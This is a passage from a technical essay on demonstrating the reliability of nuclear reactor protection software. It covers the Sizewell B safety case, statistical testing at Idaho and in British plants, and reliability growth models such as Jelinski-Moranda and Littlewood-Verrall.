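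Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report a required pfd of 1 in a billion for the protection system of the EPR, a reactor design then proposed for Britain, against 1 in 10 million for Sizewell B. Faster computers make very large numbers of tests possible. If engineers could simulate each demand in one second, 1,000 machines could run the 4.6 billion tests needed for the EPR figure in about 53 days. But at that scale other doubts are larger than the statistical one, such as whether the test equipment feeds in the right signals and whether the oracle, which decides if each response was correct, can be trusted. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the oracle and the program are based on the same misunderstanding, passing a billion more tests will leave that chance almost unchanged.

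## The Sizewell B protection software and its 5,000 simulated demands

British engineers faced these limits with a real program at Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. Construction began in July 1988, and the plant first supplied the grid in February 1995, according to *Fallstudie* (Ulbrich, 2024), a German university lecture on the plant's protection system. During that time, the plant's owner, Nuclear Electric, had to persuade the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII) that it was safe to rely on software to shut the reactor down.

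### Two systems and their numbers

In June 1989, an MP asked the government whether it was wise to depend solely on computers for safety at Sizewell B and a similar plant planned for Hinkley Point. The minister replied that each plant would have two protection systems (Hansard, 1989). A computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, meaning every fault the designers had to allow for. A secondary system without computers would protect against "the less unlikely faults".

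The primary system has four guardlines, each in a separate place with its own sensors, computers, cables and power supplies. They exchange signals over optical links, so an electrical fault in one cannot spread to another. Each guardline has a dedicated circuit for the two-out-of-four vote. The system has to work with one guardline under maintenance and another broken, which leaves the two needed for the vote. The secondary system uses analogue circuits.

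The protection software has about 100,000 unique lines of source code, according to a technical report quoted in The Shape of Code's 2013 blog post *Street cred has no place in guidelines for nuclear power stations*. A typical processor runs between 10,000 and 40,000 of them. Each guardline also has about 100,000 lines of configuration and calibration data. Littlewood and colleagues, whose 1998 report examined the Sizewell B case, regard calibration data as another form of software. On that view, the engineers had to get at least twice the usual figure of 100,000 lines right.

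The safety case needed a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000 from the primary system and 1 in 10,000 from the simpler secondary system. The combined figure of 1 in 10 million holds only if the two systems fail independently, and only for plant faults that both cover.

If one such plant fault happens every ten years, an unprotected event follows about once in 100 million years. Some rarer plant faults are covered only by the primary system. One expected once in 10,000 years would lead to an unprotected event about once in 10 million years, so it contributes ten times as much risk as the common fault. If the software's true pfd were 1 in 100, this rarer fault would lead to an unprotected event about once in a million years, with no second automatic system to compensate. Much of the later argument was about these rarer plant faults.

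### How the claim became more modest

The reliability claim for the primary system seems to have been ten times stronger at first. Ulbrich gives the permitted pfd as 1 in 1,000 for a single guardline and 1 in 10,000 for all four together. Redundancy could not justify the lower figure for software faults, because all four guardlines ran the same program.

Two NII inspectors, Hunns and Wainwright, set out the regulator's view in 1991. As Littlewood and colleagues summarise it, the NII would accept that software could reach 1 in 10,000 if it fully met a demanding "special case procedure". The inspectors judged that nobody could demonstrate 1 in 100,000 with the techniques then available, partly because mathematical proof was not ready for industrial use. Any shortfall against the procedure would weaken even the claim of 1 in 10,000. The NII also wanted a margin between the reliability the evidence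 supported and the minimum the plant needed.

Those conditions probably explain why the safety case ended with a claim of 1 in 1,000 for the primary system's probability of failure on demand. The overall risk at Sizewell B varied little over some range of that probability, because the plant had so much other protection. The weaker claim left room for doubt about the evidence, but it also made the safety case more dependent on the secondary system.

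Consent to run the reactor depended on more than a reliability figure. In November 1990, engineers were testing a prototype, and none of its hardware would go into the reactor. That month a minister told Parliament that the NII would not allow fuel loading, then due in December 1993, until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system (Hansard, 1990). In October 1991, another minister said the NII wanted a robust demonstration of excellence in production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to production. The minister also said, according to Hansard, that the NII had published its requirements. These requirements were an early form of the two-part argument that British regulators still expect. The inspectors also met regulators from the United States, Canada and France who had assessed such systems (Hansard, 1992).

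### Checks on the code

Westinghouse, which supplied the software, checked it first. Ulbrich estimates that the later checks took about 250 person-years, roughly as much effort as Westinghouse had already put in.

As part of this work, an engineering company, NNC, reviewed the requirements, specifications, source code and data. A team at Nuclear Electric checked that the design and the software specification included the system's requirements.

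A third team, at TA Consultancy Services, analysed the code mathematically with MALPAS, a set of tools developed in British defence research. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes the work. The analysis was "static" because the analysts examined the program without running it, and "retrospective" because they started from code that already existed.

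The analysts first translated the code into MALPAS's own language, which had no equivalent for some features of the original. They then worked through the program one procedure at a time, starting with those that called no others and using simple stand-ins for any called procedures. For each procedure, the tool produced a formula linking outputs to inputs, which the analysts compared with the specification. They also wrote conditions that had to hold before and after the procedure ran, and used the tool to check that the code met them. Some formulas were so unwieldy that the analysis failed until somebody rewrote them. Because the analysts could make mistakes when writing the conditions, they followed a manual of about 200 pages and reviewed one another's work.

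The analysts sent Nuclear Electric about 2,000 comments. About 8% called for non-critical changes to the code, about 40% called for changes to the requirements or specification, and the rest called for no change. None reported a possible malfunction of the protection system. This is good evidence that the code met its requirements and specification, but weaker evidence that those documents were correct, since about 800 of the comments called for changes to them.

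A compiler can make mistakes when it turns correct source code into machine instructions, so Nuclear Electric compared the source code with the contents of the memory chips that would go into the plant. Two of its engineers, Pavey and Winsborrow, presented the method at a workshop in Prague in April 1992. They translated the machine instructions into MALPAS's language, derived from the source code the conditions that each piece should satisfy, and used MALPAS to check whether the instructions satisfied them.

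The comparison found 11 mismatches, one of which was a serious compiler defect that reviewers could have missed even if they had read the source code perfectly. These results are less well sourced than the rest. Ulbrich takes them from a 2001 doctoral thesis and says that they leaked out without official publication. The method failed to distinguish between whole numbers stored in 8, 16 and 32 bits, so people had to add the distinction by hand where they thought it mattered. Faults like Daniels and Tudor's overflowing counter depend on that distinction.

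Engineers still use the approach. Atkins is to apply MALPAS to protection software for Hinkley Point C, which is under construction. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* calls this the biggest formal proof yet completed with the tool.

### What 5,000 tests support

The last kind of check was to run the system. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) described a programme planned for the second half of 1992. It would use a representative set of the equipment and a test harness developed by Rolls-Royce and Associates. A test took about five minutes on average.

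The final version of the system went through 5,000 simulated demands in support of a pfd of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, according to Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*. At five minutes each, that is about 17 days of continuous running on one rig. If every test was a fair sample of real demands and none failed, the usual formula gives these bounds:

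| Confidence | Bound on the pfd | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00014 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 95% | 0.00060 | 1 in 1,670 |
| 99% | 0.00092 | 1 in 1,086 |

The tests support the claim in the safety case, with about 9% more of them than the minimum of 4,603. They fall well short of supporting a pfd of 1 in 10,000, because the upper bound at 99% confidence is about nine times that figure. They give only 39% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000.

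The small surplus gives some protection against mistakes in judging the tests. If the testers had missed one failure among the 5,000, confidence in 1 in 1,000 would fall from 99.3% to about 96%, which is still within the 95% to 99% range that ONR now expects.

The same rig would have had to run for about 160 days without a failure to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence. That is a long time, but reasonable for a plant that took more than six years to build. Ulbrich gives a far higher number of tests, about 55,000 randomly generated cases. If all of those had been representative, free of failures and run on the final version, they would have supported a pfd of about 1 in 11,900, so the tests alone would have justified the 1 in 10,000 claim.

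The two test counts are hard to reconcile, but they may describe different things. Bishop and Povyakalo count only tests of the final version, and many of the others may have been run on earlier versions. Random tests are also not necessarily representative, because a generator that picks combinations of readings at random will not match the proportions in which demands would arise at the plant. The figure of 5,000 is therefore safer to use for a claim about the pfd.

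There was a further restriction. Only part of the system's hardware was available for statistical testing, and the same was true later at Hinkley Point C. Bishop and Povyakalo worked out what tests on separate parts can support. They consider every combination of parts whose joint failure would defeat the system, and add up the failure-free tests on the parts in each combination. The smallest total, N, then takes the place of the number of whole-system tests:

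bound on the pfd = ln(1/α) / N

where α is 0.01 for 99% confidence. The formula does not assume that parts fail independently.

All four guardlines run the same program, so 5,000 tests of one guardline on a rig are as good as 5,000 tests of all four, provided that they receive the same inputs. But if the system also depends on software that was never on the rig and could by itself make the system fail, N is zero and the tests put no bound on the pfd of the whole system. Engineers would have to find other evidence for that software.

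### The public dispute

In June 1992, before most of this evidence existed, the government's Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations discussed its concern that such complex software would contain undetected design faults and that the secondary system did not cover every plant fault. The NII had separately asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending the secondary system as a "prudent" measure, according to The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992). A company spokesman denied that the secondary system was inadequate and said Nuclear Electric would meet its legal duty to reduce the risk as far as was reasonably practicable.

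The British Computer Society, the professional body for computing, went further in an open letter to the NII, reported in *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993). The society found it "unsatisfactory" to have to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. It saw gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, so errors might remain. It made seven recommendations on the software and suggested upgrading the secondary system. Brian Wichmann, who chaired the group behind the letter, said that Nuclear Electric had "undoubtedly" done a good job, but doubted that anyone could rely on so much code.

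Roy White, the company's control and instrumentation manager at Sizewell, called the letter very positive and promised a response. He added that the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. This was true, since a claim of 1 in 1,000 allows for faults, but it answered the point about the secondary system less well. The rarer plant faults had no second automatic system to make up for a software failure. Whether 1 in 1,000 was good enough for them depended on how rare they were and how much confidence the evidence deserved. The MALPAS analysis partly addressed the gap between program and specification, but it did not reduce the program's length.

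People well outside the profession also took up the matter. By late January 1993, the Department of Trade and Industry had answered about 300 pre-printed postcards on the subject, and six MPs had forwarded letters from constituents (Hansard, 1993). In March, a minister told Parliament that the NII had replied to the computer society and did not think the society's points raised any new safety issues (Hansard, 1993). Late in the year, reporters were asking instead about a computer virus at the site. One person there complained to Virus Bulletin (1993) that "the system has not had a fair hearing".

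The NII's assessment of the safety case for the primary system took longer than the original timetable allowed. It was still unfinished in October 1993, two months before the date previously set for fuel loading, according to Hansard (1993).

### What the study group concluded

In March 1995, a month after the plant began generating, the advisory committee set up a study group on computers in safety-critical roles. The group included people from both sides of the argument over testing. Bev Littlewood, who had long argued for measuring software reliability statistically, chaired it. The two inspectors behind the NII's 1991 position also took part, Hunns as the regulator's observer and Wainwright as technical secretary.

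According to the group's 1998 report, the safety case's assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the software met its target pfd of 1 in 1,000. They based this on the quality of the development process, analysis of the finished product and dynamic testing. Other experts thought that the company should also have run tests statistically representative of real demands, to gain more confidence in the same pfd rather than to claim a lower one. Littlewood and colleagues could find no objective principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary.

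This part of the report is hard to reconcile with the 5,000 tests, which were meant to provide that kind of evidence. The representative tests may have come too late to influence the assessors, or the critics may not have accepted them as representative. Either way, the assessors' agreement rested on a judgement about many kinds of evidence rather than on the statistical bound.

For future cases, the group leaned towards the critics. It recommended that safety cases include, as one source of evidence, a measurement of software reliability from tests or operating experience. It wanted designers to keep the most critical functions, such as the trip, well isolated from everything else, so that safety would depend on less code. It also thought that some plants might need a very simple back-up, possibly without software. The group still thought that computers in protection systems could make plants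 safer, and that the main difficulty was demonstrating this in advance.

The Sizewell B demonstration was also expensive. The report describes the cost per safety function as very high for the "rather modest integrity" claimed in the safety case. It recommends that the industry record the lessons while people still remember them.

### What years of service add

Sizewell B has been running for more than 30 years, and its operator hopes to continue until 2055, according to ONR (2025). For the pfd, this long period is a much smaller test than the 17 days on a rig, because operation tests the pfd only when a real demand occurs.

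Suppose the plant makes one real demand on the primary system each year and the system has handled all of them correctly. Thirty years of such demands would support a pfd of only about 1 in 7 at 99% confidence, and 60 years about 1 in 14. Adding the thirty demands to the 5,000 simulated ones would move the bound from 1 in 1,086 to 1 in 1,093. Littlewood and colleagues likewise considered simulated experience more valuable than real experience for a reactor protection system, because real demands are so few.

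Service exposes the software to conditions that a five-minute test leaves out, such as months of continuous running, ageing sensors and maintenance work. It also shows how the computers behave when their hardware fails. The CANDU reactors in Canada had accumulated 288 computer-years of operation by 1991, and every computer failure in that time had been in the safe direction, towards an unnecessary shutdown. In the conventional parts of the same systems, about one failure in four was potentially unsafe. The study group attributed the difference largely to self-checks that catch a failing processor or memory early. Those checks detect hardware faults, so they would not reveal a mistake in the trip logic itself.

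## Making simulated tests represent real demands

The reliability bound from 5,000 failure-free tests at Sizewell B depends on the tests being a fair sample of real demands. Nobody can collect such a sample at a working plant, because demands are rare and many kinds have never happened. Engineers instead have to define a population of possible accidents, decide how likely each one is, and simulate the sensor readings. ONR notes that much of the effort in statistical testing goes into specifying this mix of accidents, called the operational profile, and building the harness, the equipment that feeds signals to the system.

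### Building a test

The Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho exposes experiments to radiation in water-filled loops that pass through its core. A computer system controls one of these loops and signals for a reactor trip if two out of three sensors show that the loop's flow, pressure or temperature has passed a limit. *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) describes how two American national laboratories tested this trip function for the NRC with 10,000 simulated demands.

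The testers started from the reactor's risk model, which lists combinations of component failures that could disturb the loop enough to need a trip. They made 10,000 random draws from the 200 most frequent combinations, weighted by frequency.

A risk model records that a valve closes or a pump fails, but a simulation also requires the speed and extent of each event. The testers therefore sorted the combinations into 13 types of physical effect and gave each type a range of values. A flow-control valve, for example, could take 15 to 45 seconds to close, with every time in that range equally likely. A script picked a value for each draw, and RELAP5, a program that simulates water and heat moving through reactor piping, calculated the pressures, temperatures and flows every tenth of a second. Four personal computers finished the 10,000 simulations in a few days.

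A test computer turned the results into electric currents like those from real sensors and fed them to a development copy of the system, which ran the same software version as the reactor. The test computer also recorded when each trip signal came. The laboratories eventually counted no failures in 10,000 tests. With a uniform prior, that gives a mean probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 1 in 10,000, which was the system's reliability goal. At 99% confidence, the same tests only support a claim that the pfd is below about 1 in 2,200.

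Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed much of the profile. They simulated only full-power operation, and they had no strong basis for the limits of some ranges. They made a pump losing power and a pump seizing equally likely, although they expected power loss to be much more common. They also left out accidents too fast for the system, which can take 0.3 seconds to complete a cycle of its program. The estimated pfd therefore does not cover those accidents, and a risk model that uses it has to assume that the system will not stop them.

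### Conditions for a valid test

ONR expects testers to draw transients at random, weight them by how often each kind of demand occurs, and make sure that no test affects the result of another. The system must start every test in the same state and have the same configuration as in service. If the plant has four divisions and the test rig has one, somebody must justify the difference.

The Idaho rig only partly met these conditions. It supplied realistic values for 14 of the system's 235 inputs and held the rest fixed, on the assumption that they did not affect the trip. That assumption is probably true, but a similar one proved wrong for the ship's radar in the North Sea, whose makers were confident that it did not use satellite signals. Between tests, the rig fed in two seconds of normal readings to clear the alarms, but this may not have cleared everything in the computer's memory.

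According to Bishop and Povyakalo, testing at high speed is legitimate only if the system's response does not depend on how long it has been running since its last reset. A long trial can check this. ONR suggests running the complete system on site for an extended period before the reactor starts up, and gives 12 months as an example for a reactor safety system of the highest class. That is long enough to expose the overflowing millisecond counter that short tests miss, if nobody restarts the computers during the trial.

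### When the mix of demands is wrong

Suppose testers run 46,000 tests without a failure to support a pfd of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence. One class of demand, perhaps a particular kind of pipe break, makes up 1% of real demands, but the testers underestimate its frequency and give it only 0.1% of the tests, or 46.

Those 46 passes show only that the system fails on fewer than about 1 in 10 demands of that class. Since the class makes up 1% of real demands, it alone could contribute 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the pfd, ten times the claim. The other 45,954 tests do nothing to rule this out. If the testers notice the mistake, they need only 414 more tests of the neglected class to bring its possible contribution down to 1 in 10,000.

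Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, turn this reasoning into a general formula. Let pᵢ be the share of real demands in class i, and nᵢ the number of failure-free tests of that class. Then

bound on the pfd = ln(1/α) × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ

where α is 0.01 for 99% confidence. To see why, let qᵢ be the unknown probability of failure on a demand of class i. A run without failures is plausible, at the chosen confidence level, only if the sum of all the nᵢqᵢ is no more than about ln(1/α). This works like a budget. Each unit of unreliability in class i uses up nᵢ of the budget and adds pᵢ to the system's pfd. The worst case spends the whole budget on the class with the fewest tests for its share of real demands.

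If the test mix matches the real one, the bound reduces to the usual ln(1/α)/N for N tests. Otherwise, it is multiplied by the largest ratio of a class's real share to its test share. In the Idaho tests, pumps losing power made up half of the simulated pump failures. Even if they make up all of the real ones, this mismatch raises the bound by at most a factor of two.

The formula is valid only if the classes do not overlap, the tests are independent and the testers detect every failure. The tests within each class must also be typical of that class, so a "pipe break" class that contains only small breaks provides no evidence about large ones. At 99% confidence, the formula is slightly cautious when the critical class has many tests and can be much too cautious when it has only a few.

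Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate it with 3,000 tests in five classes, which give a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence if the mix is right. The rarest class has only six tests, 0.2% of the total. Suppose the real share of any one class could be up to 10 percentage points higher than its test share:

| Extra tests | Total tests | Worst-case bound on the pfd |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.040 |
| 300 in the rarest class | 3,300 | 0.0022 |
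| 300 in every class | 4,500 | 0.0010 |

These are the exact bounds. For the first row, the simple formula gives 0.051, while an earlier formula, which Ehrenberger published in 2013, gives 0.0021, about a nineteenth of the exact bound.

A small minimum number of tests for each rare class is often enough. With 50 very rare classes, a minimum of five tests each adds at most 250 to a trial of 4,600. Engineers need more tests when they know less about how often each class occurs. If they know only that no class makes up more than a fifth of real demands, every class needs a fifth of the usual number of tests. With 20 classes, the total is four times the usual number.

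Allowances of this kind do not cover a class of demands that nobody listed. If unlisted demands make up 1 in 1,000 of the real ones, the system could fail on every one of them, adding 0.001 to the pfd, and still pass every test. The formula allows for wrong frequencies, but the list of demands has to come from knowledge of the plant.

Even a perfectly representative mix of tests can include too few cases of rare plant faults. Suppose demands come about once a year and one kind of plant fault happens once in 10,000 years. A set of 5,000 tests in the right proportions would probably include that fault once or not at all. At Sizewell B, the software was the only automatic protection against some rare plant faults, and an average pfd over all demands is a poor guide to how reliably it would respond to them. Chu and colleagues propose running separate tests for each accident sequence in the risk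 model, so that each gets its own pfd. This better matches how risk models use the pfd, but each sequence then needs a full set of tests.

### Testing the parts separately

Bishop and Povyakalo's 2020 component formula counts only the tests on the least-tested set of parts whose combined failure could make the system fail. This has a surprising consequence for systems that use different software in each channel.

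Suppose a system has three channels with a two-out-of-three vote, and 3,000 failure-free tests are divided among them. If all three channels run the same program, any division gives a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence, because they share every fault. If the programs differ, two channels might share a fault that the third lacks, and tests of the third would never reveal it. An even division, with 1,000 tests each, then gives a bound of 0.0015. If one channel gets 2,800 tests and the others 100 each, the bound is 0.015, fifteen times higher than with identical programs.

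The formula gives no credit for the chance that different programs have different faults, because Bishop and Povyakalo know of no justified limit on how often two programs share a fault. Its result therefore does not imply that using different programs makes a system less reliable. Engineers who want credit for the difference have to argue for it separately.

How testers divide tests among parts also matters when some parts are more critical than others. Suppose a system needs one essential part and either of two alternatives. With 3,000 tests shared equally, the bound is 0.003. Giving half of the tests to the essential part and a quarter to each alternative improves the bound to 0.002.

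The calculation treats every system failure as a combination of failures in parts that have each received realistic inputs. Tests of individual parts may miss a mistake in how the parts exchange signals. Tests of the assembled system, even if few, are the obvious way to check for such mistakes.

### Deciding whether a test passed

Bishop and Povyakalo consider the oracle problem fairly easy for reactor protection, since every simulated plant fault should cause a trip. But ONR warns that creating an oracle can be difficult. The Idaho tests support ONR's warning, because a trip must also happen at the right time.

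When the laboratories first ran their 10,000 tests, the oracle flagged 964 trips as early and 27 as late. The testers had assumed that each system cycle took exactly 0.3 seconds, when it took between 0.1 and 0.3. They had also added artificial noise to the signals, which they then removed. They recalibrated the equipment and wrote a new rule that a trip could come no earlier than the first reading past the limit in two of three sensors, and no later than half a second after three such readings in a row.

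On the second run of the same 10,000 tests, 16 trips were early and 45 late. All the late ones involved one group of temperature sensors, and all the early ones involved the inlet pressure. This pattern suggested small errors in the hardware that converts the signals. After the testers corrected for those errors, only four early trips and no late ones remained. They attributed those four to the equipment too.

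That explanation is convincing for the timing anomalies, but less so for one test in the first run, in which the system appeared not to trip at all. The testers could not reproduce the failure and attributed it to the test equipment. However, the test computer and the system ran on separate clocks, so repeating a test did not repeat its exact timing. A software fault that depends on timing could therefore also disappear on a second attempt. If the failure was genuine, the bound from 10,000 tests at 99% confidence would be about 1 in 1,500 instead of 1 in 2,200.

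The opposite mistake is to pass a test that the system failed. If an oracle detects only a fraction d of failures, and misses the rest haphazardly, then

bound on the pfd = ln(1/α) / (N × d)

With 46,050 tests, an oracle that catches 90% of failures weakens a bound of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,000, and one that catches half weakens it to 1 in 5,000. These losses are fairly small, but the loss is much greater if the oracle always misses one kind of failure. For example, an oracle that checks only whether a trip occurred will pass every trip that came too late, so no number of tests can put a bound on how often trips are late.

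Tests can miss failures when the specification is wrong. The Idaho oracle calculated the expected trip times from the system's own trip limits, so it would have passed a system whose limits were wrong for the reactor. Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen (1997), in *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems*, a study for the Finnish nuclear regulator, would probably count a failure caused by software following a faulty specification, because it casts doubt on the development process. They also advise testers to define what counts as a failure before testing begins, when results can't yet influence the definition.

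Another option is to compare the system with something that does the same job. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes how EDF, which operates Britain's nuclear power stations, replaced an obsolete controller for a steam pressure relief valve. The testers compared the new controller with both a computer model and the old controller. The comparison revealed that they had configured the new controller wrongly because they lacked information about its internal control method. After they corrected the configuration, it passed every test. Such a comparison can still miss a mistake that the old and new devices share.

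### Smaller claims and other campaigns

Most statistical testing in British plants has supported much weaker claims than 1 in 10,000, which need far fewer tests. *Application of Statistical Testing to the Data Processing and Control System* (Gough and Kuball, 2014) describes a replacement for the ageing data processing system at the Dungeness B power station. The target for the more critical parts of the software was a pfd below 1 in 100. The system passed 395 tests without a failure, which gives just over 98% confidence, and another 64 would have given 99%. Even for this small number of tests, the team had to develop many supporting tools and procedures.

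EDF has also tested smart devices, which are bought-in instruments that contain software. One campaign tested relays that protect the motors of gas circulators, the machines that drive coolant gas through a reactor. It demonstrated a pfd better than 1 in 100, with what Kuball calls high confidence, and cost about £50,000 to £70,000. Specifying the tests took three to six months, and running and analysing them took about six more. In each operating sequence, the testers gave equal weight to four protection functions, such as overload and earth-fault protection. Equal weights are sensible when nobody knows the true frequencies, because Bishop and Povyakalo's formula shows that getting the mix of these four wrong could raise the bound on the pfd by a factor of four at most.

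Another campaign tested an alarm chain with two devices. The first detects when strain readings change by more than 60 units in seven seconds, and the second raises the alarm. EDF could not run large numbers of tests on the whole chain, so it tested each device about 3,000 times. At first, the detector missed some changes that were only just fast enough to need an alarm, because an undocumented feature rounded the configured time down to the nearest five seconds. The testers reconfigured it and ran a new set of tests without a failure.

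The alarm unit restarted more slowly than expected after a power cut, and its longest response time was also longer than expected. EDF consulted the manufacturer, accepted this behaviour and added it to the operating instructions. If EDF was right to accept it and the tests were realistic, the component formula gives a bound of about 1 in 650 for the chain at 99% confidence, better than the required 1 in 100. The two devices' bounds do not need to be added together, but neither set of tests would detect a fault in the connection between them.

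In these cases, besides producing a reliability figure, the tests exposed configuration mistakes that a review of the manufacturer's development process could easily have missed. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* reports a similar result for a turret control system that engineers had already tested by standard methods. Statistical testing found all the faults those methods had found, and some new ones.

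For the protection system at Hinkley Point C, EDF's 2017 plans included 50,000 tests on the final software release. If they are representative and all succeed, they will support a pfd of about 1 in 10,900 at 99% confidence. University of Bristol researchers have proposed running protection software on simulated hardware, so that testers could run many copies at once and start before the real computers are available. The university presents this as a way past current limits on what testing can demonstrate. It could make it easier to run large numbers of tests, but a mistaken profile or an oracle that misses some failures would affect every copy. Engineers would also have to show that the simulated hardware behaves like the real hardware.

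Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Testing and Reliability Modelling of Safety Software for Digital Reactor Protection System*, describe the HTR-PM, a gas-cooled reactor with pebble-shaped fuel, as having the first digital protection system designed in China for commercial operation. The system's designers, who also took part in the testing, collected reports of abnormal behaviour and built a reliability model from the severity of the faults. They used problems recorded during development as evidence, whereas a statistical test of the finished system relies on it running without failure.

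## What past failures and repairs predict: reliability growth models

A program usually fails many times before it is finished, and developers repair a fault each time. Unlike a statistical test of the final version, reliability growth models use this history. Analysts fit a trend to the failures so far and extend it to estimate how reliable the program is now, hoping to avoid tens of thousands of tests on the final version.

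Reliability growth models use a list of running times. Testers run the program until it fails, record how long it ran, repair the fault and start again. The inputs should resemble those in service, but often they do not. According to Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025), much of the published data comes from testing, where managers probably care more about finding many faults than about reproducing how customers use the program.

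### Two models

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest models in 1972. Karanta (2006), in *Methods and problems of software reliability estimation*, a survey for Finland's nuclear safety research programme, sets out its assumptions. The program starts with N faults, each fault adds the same amount φ to the failure rate, and every repair works perfectly. While testers wait for failure number i, they have made i − 1 repairs, so

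failure rate = φ × (N − i + 1)

The mean time to the next failure is 1 divided by this rate. Nobody knows N or φ, so analysts choose the values that make the observed running times most probable.

Suppose a program fails five times, after running for 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 days. The best fit is N = 6 and φ = 1/60 per day. One fault is left, the mean time to the next failure is 60 days, and the chance of running for 60 days without a failure is 37%. But the answer depends heavily on the last running time:

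| Fifth running time | Estimated initial faults | Predicted mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6.0 | 60 days |
| 40 days | 5.3 | about 160 days |
| 50 days | 5.0 | no further failures |

Kim, Jang and Ha, in *Possibilities and Limitations of Applying Software Reliability Growth Models to Safety-Critical Software*, found the same instability in a published record of 34 failures. The model estimated that the program had started with 34.003 faults, so 0.003 of a fault remained after 34 repairs. That implies about one failure in 188 years, roughly twice the failure rate they had set as the limit for nuclear safety software. If one whole fault remained, the mean time to failure would be about seven months. Kim and colleagues saw some promise in the result but warned that it might be a coincidence of the calculation.

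Littlewood and Verrall's model, from 1973, allows repairs to vary in effect. The failure rate after each repair is itself uncertain and follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. The curve has a fixed shape α and a second parameter ψ(i), which grows as repairs accumulate and pushes the likely rates down. Averaging over the possible rates gives

probability of running longer than t before failure i = (ψ(i) / (ψ(i) + t))^α

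with a mean of ψ(i)/(α − 1) if α is above 1. Taking α = 3 and ψ(i) = 6 + 10i roughly matches the original five running times. For the sixth, ψ is 66, so the mean is 33 days and the chance of lasting 60 days is 14%. With these values there is also a 42% chance that the fifth repair made the program less reliable. Jelinski and Moranda's model rules that out.

### Checking the predictions

Models fitted to the same failures have now given predictions of 60 days and 33 days. To choose between models, analysts go through the record one failure at a time, fitting each model only to the earlier failures and comparing its prediction with the actual failure time. If the model gave a 30% chance that the failure would occur by the time it did, they record 0.3. For a good model, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many low numbers mean that failures came sooner than predicted, so the model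 is too optimistic. Analysts can also multiply together the probability densities that each model gave to the actual failure times. The model with the larger product predicted better.

No model wins everywhere. Karanta reviews three comparisons:

- On 397 problems that users noticed on a workstation, the Littlewood-Verrall model and a related one did best.
- On 26 failures of a naval data system, the winners were two new models by the analysts who ran the comparison, with Jelinski-Moranda fairly close behind.
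- On an IBM project, the winner was a model in which failures accumulate along an S-shaped curve.

Littlewood was also one of the analysts in the workstation comparison, so in two of the three cases the analysts' own models performed best.

Littlewood wrote in 1996 that, when the reliability in question is modest, growth data usually give accurate measures of it, and analysts can tell when to trust those measures. Shape of Code reports that a long search of the research literature found no model good enough to estimate the chance of a failure in an hour of operation, and that Jelinski-Moranda does not match the available data sets. Part of this disagreement may be about what the models are for. Checking a model's predictions against a record of past failures tests them within the range of reliability that the record covers, but a safety case may need an extrapolation well beyond that range.

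### Why the gains run out

Littlewood gives figures for a command and control system under test. After 40 failures in 6,380 seconds of running, a growth model estimated the mean time to failure at 289 seconds. After 130 failures in 74,364 seconds, the estimate was 1,054 seconds. Total testing time had increased nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure had increased less than fourfold. As a result, the testing time rose from 22 times the estimated mean time to failure to 70 times.

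Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so testers repair them early, and each repair improves reliability a lot. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing one improves reliability less.

Adams (1984) sorted the faults in nine IBM products into eight classes by how long a fault would typically take to appear. About a third of the faults were in the rarest class, and each would appear only about once in 5,000 years. In every product, another 27% to 29% were in the second-rarest class, at about once in 1,600 years. A fault in the most conspicuous class appeared about 3,000 times as often as one in the rarest, which is hard to reconcile with Jelinski and Moranda's assumption that all faults are equal. In the first product, the two most conspicuous classes contained 1.9% of the faults but would cause about two-thirds of the failures, while the third of the faults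 in the rarest class would cause less than 1%.

Butler and Finelli asked whether a growth model could get round this. They used six programs from an experiment that Nagel and Skrivan ran for NASA, whose 1982 report Shape of Code considers the must-read paper on software faults. For one program, the probability of failure per input fell with successive repairs as follows:

0.98, 0.11, 0.0026, 0.0021, 0.0012, 0.00077

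Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures. On that line, each repair divides the failure probability by about four, and the failure probability after the next repair is 0.000063. If each input were a demand on a protection system, that would be less than one failure in 10,000 demands. But the next repair would have to reduce the failure probability twelvefold to reach that value, and none of the last three repairs had halved it.

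Even if the line were right, the program could not practically reach the aviation target. It would need 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, this last wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a better model would not solve the problem, because a reliable program rarely fails and a record of its failures therefore contains little information.

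### A worst-case bound

Most growth models are meant to give a best estimate. In *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) instead looked for the worst average failure rate a program could have after a given amount of use.

A fault that causes failures at rate λ survives a usage time T only if it never shows itself, which has probability e^(−λT). Its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is therefore λe^(−λT). This is small for a frequent fault, which somebody has almost certainly found and repaired, and small for a very rare one. It is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e about 2.718. For a program that began with N faults,

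expected failure rate ≤ N / (eT)

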